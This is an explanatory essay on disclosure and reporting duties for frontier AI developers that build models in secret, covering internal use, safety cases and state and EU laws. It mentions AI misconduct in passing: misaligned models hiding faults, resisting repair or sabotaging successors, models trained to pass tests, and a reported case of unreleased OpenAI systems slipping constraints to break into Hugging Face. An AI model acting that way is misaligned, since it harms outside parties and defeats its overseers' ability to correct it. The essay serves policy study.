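# Reporting duties for frontier AI developers who work in secret: disclosure, safety cases and confidential government briefings

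## What it means to build a frontier system in secret

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Frontier developers, the companies that build these models, train them on enormous quantities of text and other data using specialised chips. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that determines how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers usually then release the model, most often as a paid online service, and publish a system card, which is a report on what the model can do, how they tested it and what safeguards they added.

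Before a model is released, though, the developer's own staff test it and use it to write software, produce training data and run experiments. Secret development means building or using a frontier system without telling the public that it exists or what it can do. Nearly every developer does this for some weeks before a launch, and nothing obliges a developer to launch at all.

### Three kinds of secrecy

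The most familiar case is a company that sells models and publishes system cards while its staff use something stronger. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model capable of a gold-medal performance in the most prestigious mathematics competition, which it did not plan to release for months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). OpenAI had told the public that this model existed but had not published the detailed account that comes with a launch, so its newest system card described a model that was no longer the company's best at mathematics. Developers have a commercial motive for holding models back as well as a cautious one, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a developer if its rivals cannot buy it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that some advanced systems will only ever be used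 inside the company that made them.

Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. The company says it has "one goal and one product", a safe AI far more capable than people, and it plans no product cycles on the way. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that two years later SSI had published no research and its website held little beyond a short mission statement and a hiring link. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting from early 2025, says that SSI had about 20 staff, discouraged them from naming the company on their LinkedIn profiles, and required job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking cage.

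SSI cannot easily hide its size. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a stake in SSI, which *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) calls a lab with no product. SSI expects the deal to multiply its computing power tenfold within twelve months. Until then it had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites figures from The Economist that put Nvidia's share at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $8 billion. Outsiders can therefore track SSI's funding and chips, but they know almost nothing about what it produces with them. They cannot check whether SSI has kept its promise to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

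In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported a claim by Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, that the company would launch its first model within days. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, posted that he had just gained access to an unnamed model and called it the year's most important release. 机器之心 and others took the model to be SSI's. If they were right, at least one investor tried it before the public had any account of it. Sutskever stayed silent, and no launch appears to have followed.

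SSI is the extreme case of a wider pattern. Singh cites a count of 29 independent research labs founded over two years with a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent of them had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code. It is unclear how many train models near the frontier, partly because the labs disclose so little.

In a classified project, a government or its contractor builds the system under rules that can make disclosure a crime, and only people with clearance may know about it. Research on internal use has barely covered this case. Stix and colleagues mention in a footnote that AI companies might merge with government projects or come under partial state control. They don't explore the consequences, but expect many of the same concerns to remain. That seems right for accidents and theft, but the reporting problem is different. With SSI,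 the problem is that the state may know nothing. Part of the state knows everything about a classified project, but all the officials who are informed may answer to the people running it.

### What counts as internal use

Internal use means a developer's use of its own AI model, whether or not it ever releases the model. Much of the literature calls this "internal deployment", but researchers disagree about what that term covers.

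Stix and colleagues consider a system internally deployed when its developer makes it available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject this access-based definition and define internal deployment by the work a model does. They count any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, whether or not customers can also use it. They define these as tasks that materially shape the company's research, development or operating infrastructure, and they list AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for models that only the developer can use.

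The two tests can give different results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's staff used it widely in the later stages of its development, and in April 2026 the company gave access to a small set of outside cybersecurity partners. If the model still writes research code inside Anthropic as before, the privileged-task test continues to cover it, but the exclusivity test, read literally, stopped covering it when the partners gained access. Conversely, an unreleased model that only drafts office emails would meet the exclusivity test but not the privileged-task test, although Charnock and colleagues think it very likely that unreleased models will do privileged work.

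*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position. It covers every unreleased model, plus internal versions of released models that have enhanced capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters.

The privileged-task test looks like the better of the two for a reporting duty, because the danger depends far more on what a model can access and change than on whether it is on sale. Its drawback is that only the developer knows which tasks its models perform, so a regulator who adopts this definition has to rely on the developer's own inventory, whereas anyone can check whether a model is on sale.

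### How long models stay inside

Few developers publish when their staff first used a model, so outsiders can measure the time between first internal use and announcement for only a handful of models. The older point of comparison is GPT-4, which OpenAI used and tested internally for about six months before the public launch. The available figure for GPT-5 is three weeks, but Delaney and colleagues point out that this is only how long METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access before release. OpenAI's staff may well have had it longer.

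Mythos Preview has the best dates for measuring how long a developer kept a frontier model secret. An early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic said it planned no general release because the model's hacking skills would help attackers. The announcement ended the secrecy but did not release the model, so the time from internal availability to announcement needs to be measured separately from the time to release. No developer seems to have published comparable dates for a later model.

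Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4. They may be right, but three figures, one of them only a lower limit, are weak evidence of a trend. The sample is also biased. The internal period can be measured only once the developer announces the model, so the models that stay secret longest, or for good, are never counted.

### What a release tells outsiders

When a model goes on sale, many people examine it without needing the developer's permission. Users complain about its failures, and academic researchers run their own experiments and publish the results. Rival companies compare it with their own models and have good reason to expose exaggerated claims. Journalists report on all of this. Others can therefore test the claims in the developer's system card, and a false one might be exposed.

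A model that never leaves the company gets none of this attention. According to Delaney and colleagues, it misses outside red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), audits and the general scrutiny that surrounds a product launch. Developers can still invite some outside testing. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in the United States and Britain non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their defences. These episodes are good evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss. But they took place because the companies agreed to them, and a developer that doesn't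 want outside testing can refuse it.

The public loses time to prepare, too. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay of January 2025, takes image generators as its example. Without their safety restrictions, some of them can produce photorealistic pictures of almost any scene. People who know this can treat a suspicious photograph with distrust, and people who do not are easier to fool. AI Frontiers sees an opportunity in the same interval, since security firms with early access to a new model could find and repair software flaws before criminals get hold of anything similar. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity partners fits that description, but it needed the partners to know about the model. (Openness has costs of its own, and METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection.)

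### How an unreleased model can do harm

Secrecy matters more because a model can do harm before customers have it. In January 2025, many developers' safety policies still concentrated on testing before release, and METR argued that this was not enough. A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, simply because someone possesses it or uses it in private. Testing before sale suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. METR compares powerful models instead to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before anything reaches the outside world. A thief might take the weights, an employee might misuse the model, or the model might pursue goals that nobody gave it, during internal use or even during training. A safety test that comes after months of internal use is too late to prevent any of these.

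One step in the argument is in a footnote but deserves more prominence. If a developer takes a model off the market, or tells its staff to stop using it, the risk from that use ends. But once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if the developer halts all further work. On this view, the risk begins with training, well before anybody decides how to use the model.

Conditions inside a company can increase the risk. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models and the staff who work with them often have access to training infrastructure, security controls, private code and model weights, which a customer's copy could not reach. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters and will assist with requests the product would refuse. Charnock and colleagues note a further risk when a model helps build its successor. A model that is misaligned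 (its aims differ from its developer's) or compromised (an intruder has altered it) could poison the next model's training data or insert vulnerabilities into the company's code, where they might go unnoticed for a long time.

The evidence on theft is mixed. AI Frontiers cites a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and a US government employee who accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Neither episode, as described, involved stolen weights. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model is easier to steal than a public one, and think it may be harder. The stronger reason for concern is that a thief who takes the unreleased model gets the developer's most advanced work months earlier.

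METR's case in 2025 rested mostly on reasoning about what could happen. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) describes the break-in as the first in a series of cases in which the company's autonomous systems slipped their constraints. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* identifies the models as unreleased ones still under development, though the page is a repost of a news story, so that detail calls for some caution. If it is correct, models that no customer had ever used attacked an outside company.

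### Who receives the reports

Four public bodies come up repeatedly when developers account for their unreleased models, and they hold quite different powers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for national security risks before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies. AI Frontiers wanted it to start testing earlier in development. CAISI's position was shifting in October 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials from the Commerce testing unit would move to the White House. It calls the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which looks like a new name for CAISI. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar testing for the British government, also by agreement with developers.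 Both bodies have staff who can examine a model directly rather than just receive paperwork about it, but they depend on developers for access.

Legal texts define the roles of the European AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services. The AI Office oversees the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer that has signed the accompanying Code of Practice must give the office a description of how it has used and expects to use a model, including any part the model plays in building, overseeing or evaluating other models. Delaney and colleagues caution that the Act has no explicit provision on whether it covers purely internal use.

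California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), is more direct. The developers it covers must assess the risk of catastrophe from their own use of their models and send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text, but the summaries go to the state's Department of Financial Services. Whether these duties apply to a company like SSI, which has no product or revenue, depends on how each law defines the developers it covers. Even a developer that is clearly covered could start using a model internally and announce it between two quarterly summaries. Mythos Preview, for example, was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement.

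## How much to disclose, and to whom

Every reporting regime must decide who learns what. A developer can publish a fact about an unreleased model, send it to a regulator, brief a few government officials cleared to receive classified information, share it in confidence with outside experts, or tell nobody. Different facts call for different choices. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated openness about science and code from openness about safety methods, capabilities and goals, and reached different conclusions about each. People who argue for and against "transparency" are often talking about different kinds of openness.

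### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. He argued against secret development in April 2025, in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

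Kokotajlo guessed that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. GPT-4 was used internally for six months, which fits that range, and Mythos Preview for six weeks, which is shorter. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and an order to stop. Secrecy would also be easier than in earlier corporate projects, since AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

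If so, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system is aligned with its developers' aims. Similarly few executives and selected White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak information.

Kokotajlo thinks this is too few people to deal with the kind of error he fears most. Some alignment failures leave a system that lets its developers find and fix the fault, but others give the system a reason to hide the fault or resist the repair. Once a system more capable than its developers has wide access and permissions, one failure of the second kind could be catastrophic, and he expects a hurried project to produce several. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the small group in charge believes is aligned.

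He then supposes that he is wrong and the system is aligned. A handful of people would then control something more capable than any rival institution. They could use it to take over the government. They might also give in to smaller temptations, such as asking it how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made.

Telling the President would not solve this. If a company hides its project from him, an employee could blow the whistle and the White House could shut the project down. Once the company has briefed him, he is likely to regard the same employee as a traitor. A confidential briefing to a few officials can therefore protect a project from scrutiny.

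### Do more readers catch more errors?

Bostrom gives a reason to expect outsiders to help more with safety than with capability. A developer gets plenty of objective feedback on what its model can do but much less on whether the model is safe, so wishful thinking can more easily distort its beliefs about safety. People outside the project can correct that bias.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 piece in Planned Obsolescence by a METR staff member, describes how METR compiled a report on the risk of losing control of AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify every question in advance by its connection to misalignment, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any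 unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the material. When a wider range of colleagues joined the discussion, many new considerations came up.

This account comes from one insider who favours more openness. It still supports Kokotajlo's claim well, because the small group was expert and independent and still benefited from more readers. Kokotajlo estimates that disclosure would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. That range is a guess, and most of the benefit probably comes from the first few hundred independent experts, which matters when deciding whether to disclose to experts or the general public.

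Disclosure does less to solve the problem of concentrated power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that people were justified in fearing a concentration of the power to create AGI and set its values. One reader replied to Kokotajlo that whoever chooses a superintelligent system's goals holds the power, whatever the public knows, and that no working method exists for letting humanity as a whole choose. Kokotajlo partly concedes this. Under his measures, the same small group would still make the decisions, although more people would join the conversation. Disclosure does give courts, legislators and voters a chance to object in time. To do so, they need to know that the capability exists and who controls it, but they do not need the code.

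### What Kokotajlo and Ball would publish

Kokotajlo had already proposed a remedy with Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. The two disagreed about SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Their TIME article *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment.

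- **Capabilities in development.** When a developer first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, the public learns that the capability exists but not how the developer achieved it. The notice could go through the US AI Safety Institute (the body now called CAISI), which could withhold the developer's name.
- **Training goals.** Developers publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to do. Users can then tell intended behaviour from faults.
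- **Safety cases.** Developers publish their structured arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions for sensitive material. No regulator has to approve them. The purpose is to let scientists and the public look for mistakes.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection, modelled on the last version of SB 1047.

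The 2025 essay proposes much more disclosure. Once a model reached a set score on agreed tests, the developer would keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. Staff could criticise the safety case in public without clearing their comments first.

The first of the TIME measures is weak for secretive companies because it depends on the developer's own safety plan, and SSI appears to have published none. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* promises public visibility into safety practices, and the detailed text of the company's proposed federal standard would make developers publish the safety framework under which they are currently developing models. But the standard would require a system card only when a developer deploys a new model or adds a substantial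 capability to an existing one, so a model kept permanently inside the company would never need one.

### The case for secrecy

The most serious objection to openness is that it can leave developers too little time for safety work. Bostrom argues that if every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks, and it can no longer pause without losing the lead. He imagines a system that needs six months of further work on control after everything else functions. A developer more than six months ahead could do that work without being overtaken by a less careful competitor, but one with a shorter lead could not. A safeguard that makes a system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. More competitors near the front also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

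This reasoning applies fully to code and scientific methods, which are what Bostrom mainly means by openness. Announcing that a capability exists reveals far less, and he thinks the effects are mixed because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Some people who replied to Kokotajlo were more wary of disclosure. One argued that publishing internal scores, giving researchers access and letting staff talk would together reveal a great deal. Rivals would learn which research directions work and could use the evidence to raise money. They could also train their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation).

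Kokotajlo once held a similar view, but now thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, though he gives no measurement of this. Even a rival that is already working as hard as it can gains from learning which approach works. Another reader defended him by asking whether companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind. If they wouldn't, a longer lead wouldn't improve safety. The same reader suspected that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while everyone else can dismiss the rumours as hype. The investor with early access to an unnamed model in August 2026 is an example of someone with such inside knowledge.

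Much of the disagreement depends on how much disclosure would speed up rivals, which nobody in the exchange could say. The benefits of publishing test scores easily outweigh the harm if it saves a rival two weeks, but if it saves six months, the leading developer in Bostrom's argument loses the time it needed for safety work.

Planned Obsolescence concedes that complete research transparency would also essentially wipe out developers' intellectual property and eliminate a large part of the United States' lead over China. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add that disclosure could damage companies' reputations and expose them to lawsuits. They also warn that a duty to report test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, published in 2026, proposes publishing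 nearly all frontier research under an agreement between the United States and China. The plan admits that a company that cannot hide embarrassing results may avoid research that could produce them, such as tests for misbehaviour.

Openness also helps attackers. Any of ten thousand outside researchers could misuse their access, and one reader pointed out that developers do not trust academics with helpful-only models even now. Monitoring would catch some abuse, and access for ten thousand people is still far narrower than a public launch. The risk of theft is harder to dismiss, because a thief who wants a developer's newest work can learn from an announcement which company to target and when. AI Frontiers calls for developers to tell the government about their most capable internal systems, including how they use and protect them, while keeping this information from rivals and foreign states.

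### Do foreign states already know?

Kokotajlo responds to worries about China by arguing that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) will find out anyway, so secrecy mainly deceives the public at home. He cites the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He adds that safety cases and capability reports would mostly contain information that the CCP already had from spying or that would not help it race faster.

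*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) shares the premise, calling all the American frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". The public record offers limited support for such a confident judgement about hidden activity, since the breaches at OpenAI and xAI apparently involved no stolen weights. The report also treats the spying as a reason to tighten security, which a government could do instead of publishing the labs' secrets.

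The AI Futures Project's later work makes the claim look too broad. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* offers rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under different rules: about 67 per cent if nearly all research is public, 47 per cent if researchers and computers sit inside a secure boundary and auditors send out filtered reports, and 14 per cent if nobody inside may leave or communicate. The project disclaims expertise in security and would welcome better forecasts, but its numbers, taken at face value, imply that strict security would keep most methods secret. It recommends openness anyway because it fears bad regulation more than covert foreign projects, and because companies have less reason to race for better algorithms if every discovery is shared at once. Partial disclosure would do much less to remove that incentive.

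The claim is plausible for the fact that a model exists and roughly what it can do. A capable intelligence service can probably learn both, and hiding them from the home public then achieves little. The claim is much less convincing for training methods and weights, and it doesn't cover criminals or domestic rivals, who do not have a state's spies.

### Staged reporting

Kolt and colleagues, a group that included Google DeepMind staff, propose sending different information to different recipients. Only government would receive information about development and deployment, including architecture, data, computing power and training techniques. Government, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and harms (test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses) and about mitigations (such as safeguards, security standards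 and internal review). The main difference from Kokotajlo's scheme is that the public is not among the recipients.

A government body that receives such reports needs to keep them secure, understand them, have the authority and resources to act, and be independent enough to act impartially. Kolt and colleagues expect governments to need significant time to develop all of these qualities, and they suggest sending cyber and biological information to specialist agencies. Kokotajlo's argument about the President raises doubts about whether such a body would be independent. The reported move of senior American testing officials to the White House in October 2026 would bring them closer to the President, whose impartiality he questions.

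Other developers receive reports only if they contribute their own. This stops free-riding and gives companies a reason to join, but it gives little incentive to a secretive company that believes it has little to learn from the others. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a bond in advance and get it back in instalments as they report in good faith. If reporting were required by law, they would protect developers from liability arising from their reports and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

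Summaries can remove many of the drawbacks of disclosure. An account of an incident can describe the hazardous behaviour and omit the model's architecture, training, computing power and data. Removing the developer's name protects its reputation among competitors and experts, while government still gets a version that names the developer. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may guess the name from the tests described. Readers will often guess correctly because there are so few frontier developers.

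Delaying disclosure helps because a test score loses commercial value as rivals catch up. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether reports should be due a set number of days before or after deployment or when a model crosses a danger threshold, and whether government should receive them on a different schedule from everyone else. A deadline tied to release is useless for secret development, because the model may never be released. The deadline has to depend on an event inside the company, such as first internal use or a test result.

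### Five facts about one model

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that its own staff use every day, and the model has become much better at hacking. The developer has the model's test scores, its training goals, a description of the measures protecting its weights, and the new training method that produced the improvement. The table shows one defensible way to decide who should receive each piece of information.

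| Fact | Who gets the full detail | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in hacking ability | Cleared officials in a cybersecurity agency | The bare fact, after a short fixed delay |
| Test scores | The regulator and outside experts | Which danger thresholds the model has crossed |
| Training goals | Everyone | The full statement of intended behaviour |
| Weight-security measures | Cleared officials and a vetted assessor | The overall level of protection |
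| New training method | Nobody outside the company, unless it affects safety | Nothing |

**The jump in hacking ability** needs to be reported urgently, but a list of unrepaired software flaws would help attackers. That list should go at once to officials who can protect government systems and to the people who can fix the software. Kolt and colleagues would likewise let developers report dangerous capabilities to some government bodies and not others. The regulator needs to know about the jump the same day, even if it never sees the flaws. The public can be told later, while defenders work, though Ball and Kokotajlo would tell it immediately. The law should set when the delay ends, because a developer left to decide has a commercial reason to prolong it.

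**The test scores** should go in full to the regulator and outside experts, who can judge them. A score means little without the conditions of the test, such as how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. Kolt and colleagues would also share the complete results with participating developers. A summary seems wiser for that group, because exact scores show rivals how far behind they are and may help them raise money to catch up. Kokotajlo's public leaderboard carries the same risk. If the developer publishes only which thresholds the model has crossed, the public will understand less, but competitors will also learn less, and the developer can release the exact figures later.

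**The training goals** are the easiest to publish. Bostrom generally welcomes openness about goals because it favours projects whose aims many people can accept, and it gives a thief almost nothing. The reward functions that turn those goals into training signals are technical methods, and Kolt and colleagues would send them only to government. A company could publish one set of goals and train towards another, so somebody independent has to compare the published goals with the training records.

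Measures that protect a model's weights lose some of their value if a thief can read about them. Kolt and colleagues would share access controls, staff screening and auditing procedures with other developers and experts, and give known weaknesses and data-centre locations only to government. It makes sense to share these details less widely when the model is unreleased and foreign states want to steal it. Other companies can learn good security practice without seeing one developer's specific arrangements. The developer can still publish a security grade. AI Frontiers describes a RAND framework that runs from level 1, enough to deter hobby hackers, to level 5, meant to withstand the world's most elite attackers. Google has stated that its Gemini 2.5 model was aligned with level 2. An attacker learns a little from such a grade, but outsiders need it to ask why a model that can write cyberweapons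 has only level 2 protection.

A new training method is the secret that rivals most want and the hardest to recover once it leaks, because a person can often memorise an algorithmic advance and leave with it. Kolt and colleagues would still have developers describe training techniques to government, but a regulator usually needs to know only how the method affects safety, for example whether the model now reasons in a form that people cannot read. METR asked all four companies this question in its risk report. If the answer is worrying, inspectors can examine the method on the company's premises without taking a copy.

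Disclosure is hardest to decide when a method makes the model both safer and more capable. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else, and Kolt and colleagues concede that an advance in alignment can belong to two of their categories. The developer will naturally call such a method a trade secret, but the regulator should decide whether it is one, because the regulator has no product to protect.

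## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Each reporting law has at least one coverage trigger, a fact about a company or a model that brings it under a duty. The main candidates are computation, revenue, research spending, internal use, release and tested capability. Some of these triggers are much easier than others for a developer that works in secret to avoid.

### Triggers a silent developer can avoid

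A test based on release is the easiest to avoid, since a developer may never release its model. A revenue test is almost as easy to avoid for a company whose only potential product is the model it is withholding. Legislators use revenue tests to spare small businesses, but these tests can also exempt a large laboratory that is funded by investors and has little revenue.

A computation trigger applies to a developer whether or not it discloses its training run. Computation is usually measured in operations, the individual arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. The developer knows roughly how big a run will be before starting, because it has to reserve the chips. However, computation only approximates danger, and better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations. A trigger based on research spending is similarly hard to avoid, though a law would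 have to specify whether chips count when a company buys them, rents them or receives them in exchange for shares. One bill before the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the act that the state later passed, would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing to train.

Internal use and tested capability track the risk more closely, but both depend on facts that only the developer has. A company can avoid a capability trigger by not running the test. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) warns that companies can also train their models to pass. The paper adds that a model can move gradually from experiment to everyday work, so internal use may have no obvious starting date. It suggests basing duties on whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure,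 and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Its alternative is to start duties once the total computation spent running a model reaches a limit. That would be easier to verify but might not track the risk.

A sensible law would use the amount of computation to decide which developers are covered and internal use of a model to decide when their reports are due. The American state laws come close to this, but they reserve most of the important duties for companies with high revenue.

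### What the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same basic definitions. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes count towards the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

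An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. A secret project inside Google would count as large because of Google's sales. An investor's revenue counts toward an independent laboratory's total only if the investor controls the laboratory, so Nvidia's stake in SSI would not by itself make SSI a large developer. A laboratory that launched its first product in January 2027 and earned billions that year would still not become a large developer until January 2028.

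California's legislators originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they raised it to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, among other changes made in response to the bill's opponents. A company with no sales would have fallen below either threshold.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer by its spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million across all its frontier training. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027, brought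 the act into line with California's. This makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but because the amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test, a laboratory with no revenue would not count as a large developer, however much it spent on training.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. It exempts academic research by universities in the state. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed.

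Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same thresholds. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must register from that date, and from 2028 they must also publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. The duty to send summaries of internal-use risk has no start date of its own, so it appears to begin a year before the framework duty.

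Small differences in wording can determine whether a developer is covered while it is still training a model. California and New York count the computing power that a developer "has used, or intends to use", so a laboratory becomes a frontier developer when it begins a run that it plans to take past 10^26 operations. Illinois left out "or intends to use", so a lawyer could argue that a developer there has no duties under the law until its total exceeds 10^26.

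All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation. Illinois also excludes access given mainly for research. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity partners would count as deployment if the partners mainly used it to protect their own software, but perhaps not if they were mainly testing it. A developer can therefore give many outsiders access to a model without having to publish a report.

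According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major one. That reasoning fails for a company with no outside users, so the state would have to show some other connection, such as staff, offices or computers within its borders. In New York, a single employee running the model from Manhattan might be enough, since the act covers models operating there "in part", but nobody has tested this in court.

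The laws are even less suited to secret government work. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so neither act covers a federal laboratory. Both acts can cover a private contractor, but all three states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A contractor building a classified system would therefore have a strong argument that the reporting duties don't cover most of its work.

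### Undefined words and the federal bill

Kwon and Casper studied four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. They found that each left some way for internal systems to escape the intended oversight. They praised the two state laws for mentioning internal use explicitly, but objected that both require safety frameworks to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" without defining "extensively". The word could refer to hours of use, the number of staff using the model, or how much the company depends on the results.

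This criticism is correct but applies to less of the two laws than Kwon and Casper imply. They call extensive use the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations, but the word "extensive" appears in the statutes only in the list of things a safety framework must describe, where it governs when a developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards. The duty to send the state summaries of risk from internal use applies however limited that use is. A more serious weakness is that this duty covers a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that assesses little has little to send. Illinois copied the undefined word "extensive" in July 2026. New York's Department of Financial Services could define it by regulation, because the amended act lets the department make rules.

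The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, depends much more on release. It would require developers of advanced systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and supply code, training data and model weights on request. As Kwon and Casper read it, a company that trained a model with 10^26 operations for its own research would arguably have to take part. But the bill would enforce this by banning the deployment of systems that don't comply. It defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a developer that never intends to deploy.

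The paper's account of state laws is out of date in two places. It compares California, which does not require developers to register, with New York, which does, but Illinois now requires registration too. The paper also criticizes the state laws for having no independent check on what developers report. That criticism no longer holds for Illinois, where annual audits of large developers start in 2028.

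### Does the EU Act reach internal use?

The EU AI Act's rules for frontier developers apply to general-purpose AI models. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and there is no revenue test. The Act is difficult to apply to secret development because it grew out of product law and its duties depend on two events. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI *system* for first use in the EU, whether by someone else or by the provider itself.

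Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, has made the fullest case that the EU AI Act covers internal use. His memorandum, summarised in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), identifies four ways the Act might apply. A developer might put a system into service in the EU for its own use, or place it on the market by making it available for business there, including its own business. Its staff in the EU might use the system, or use its output while the system runs abroad.

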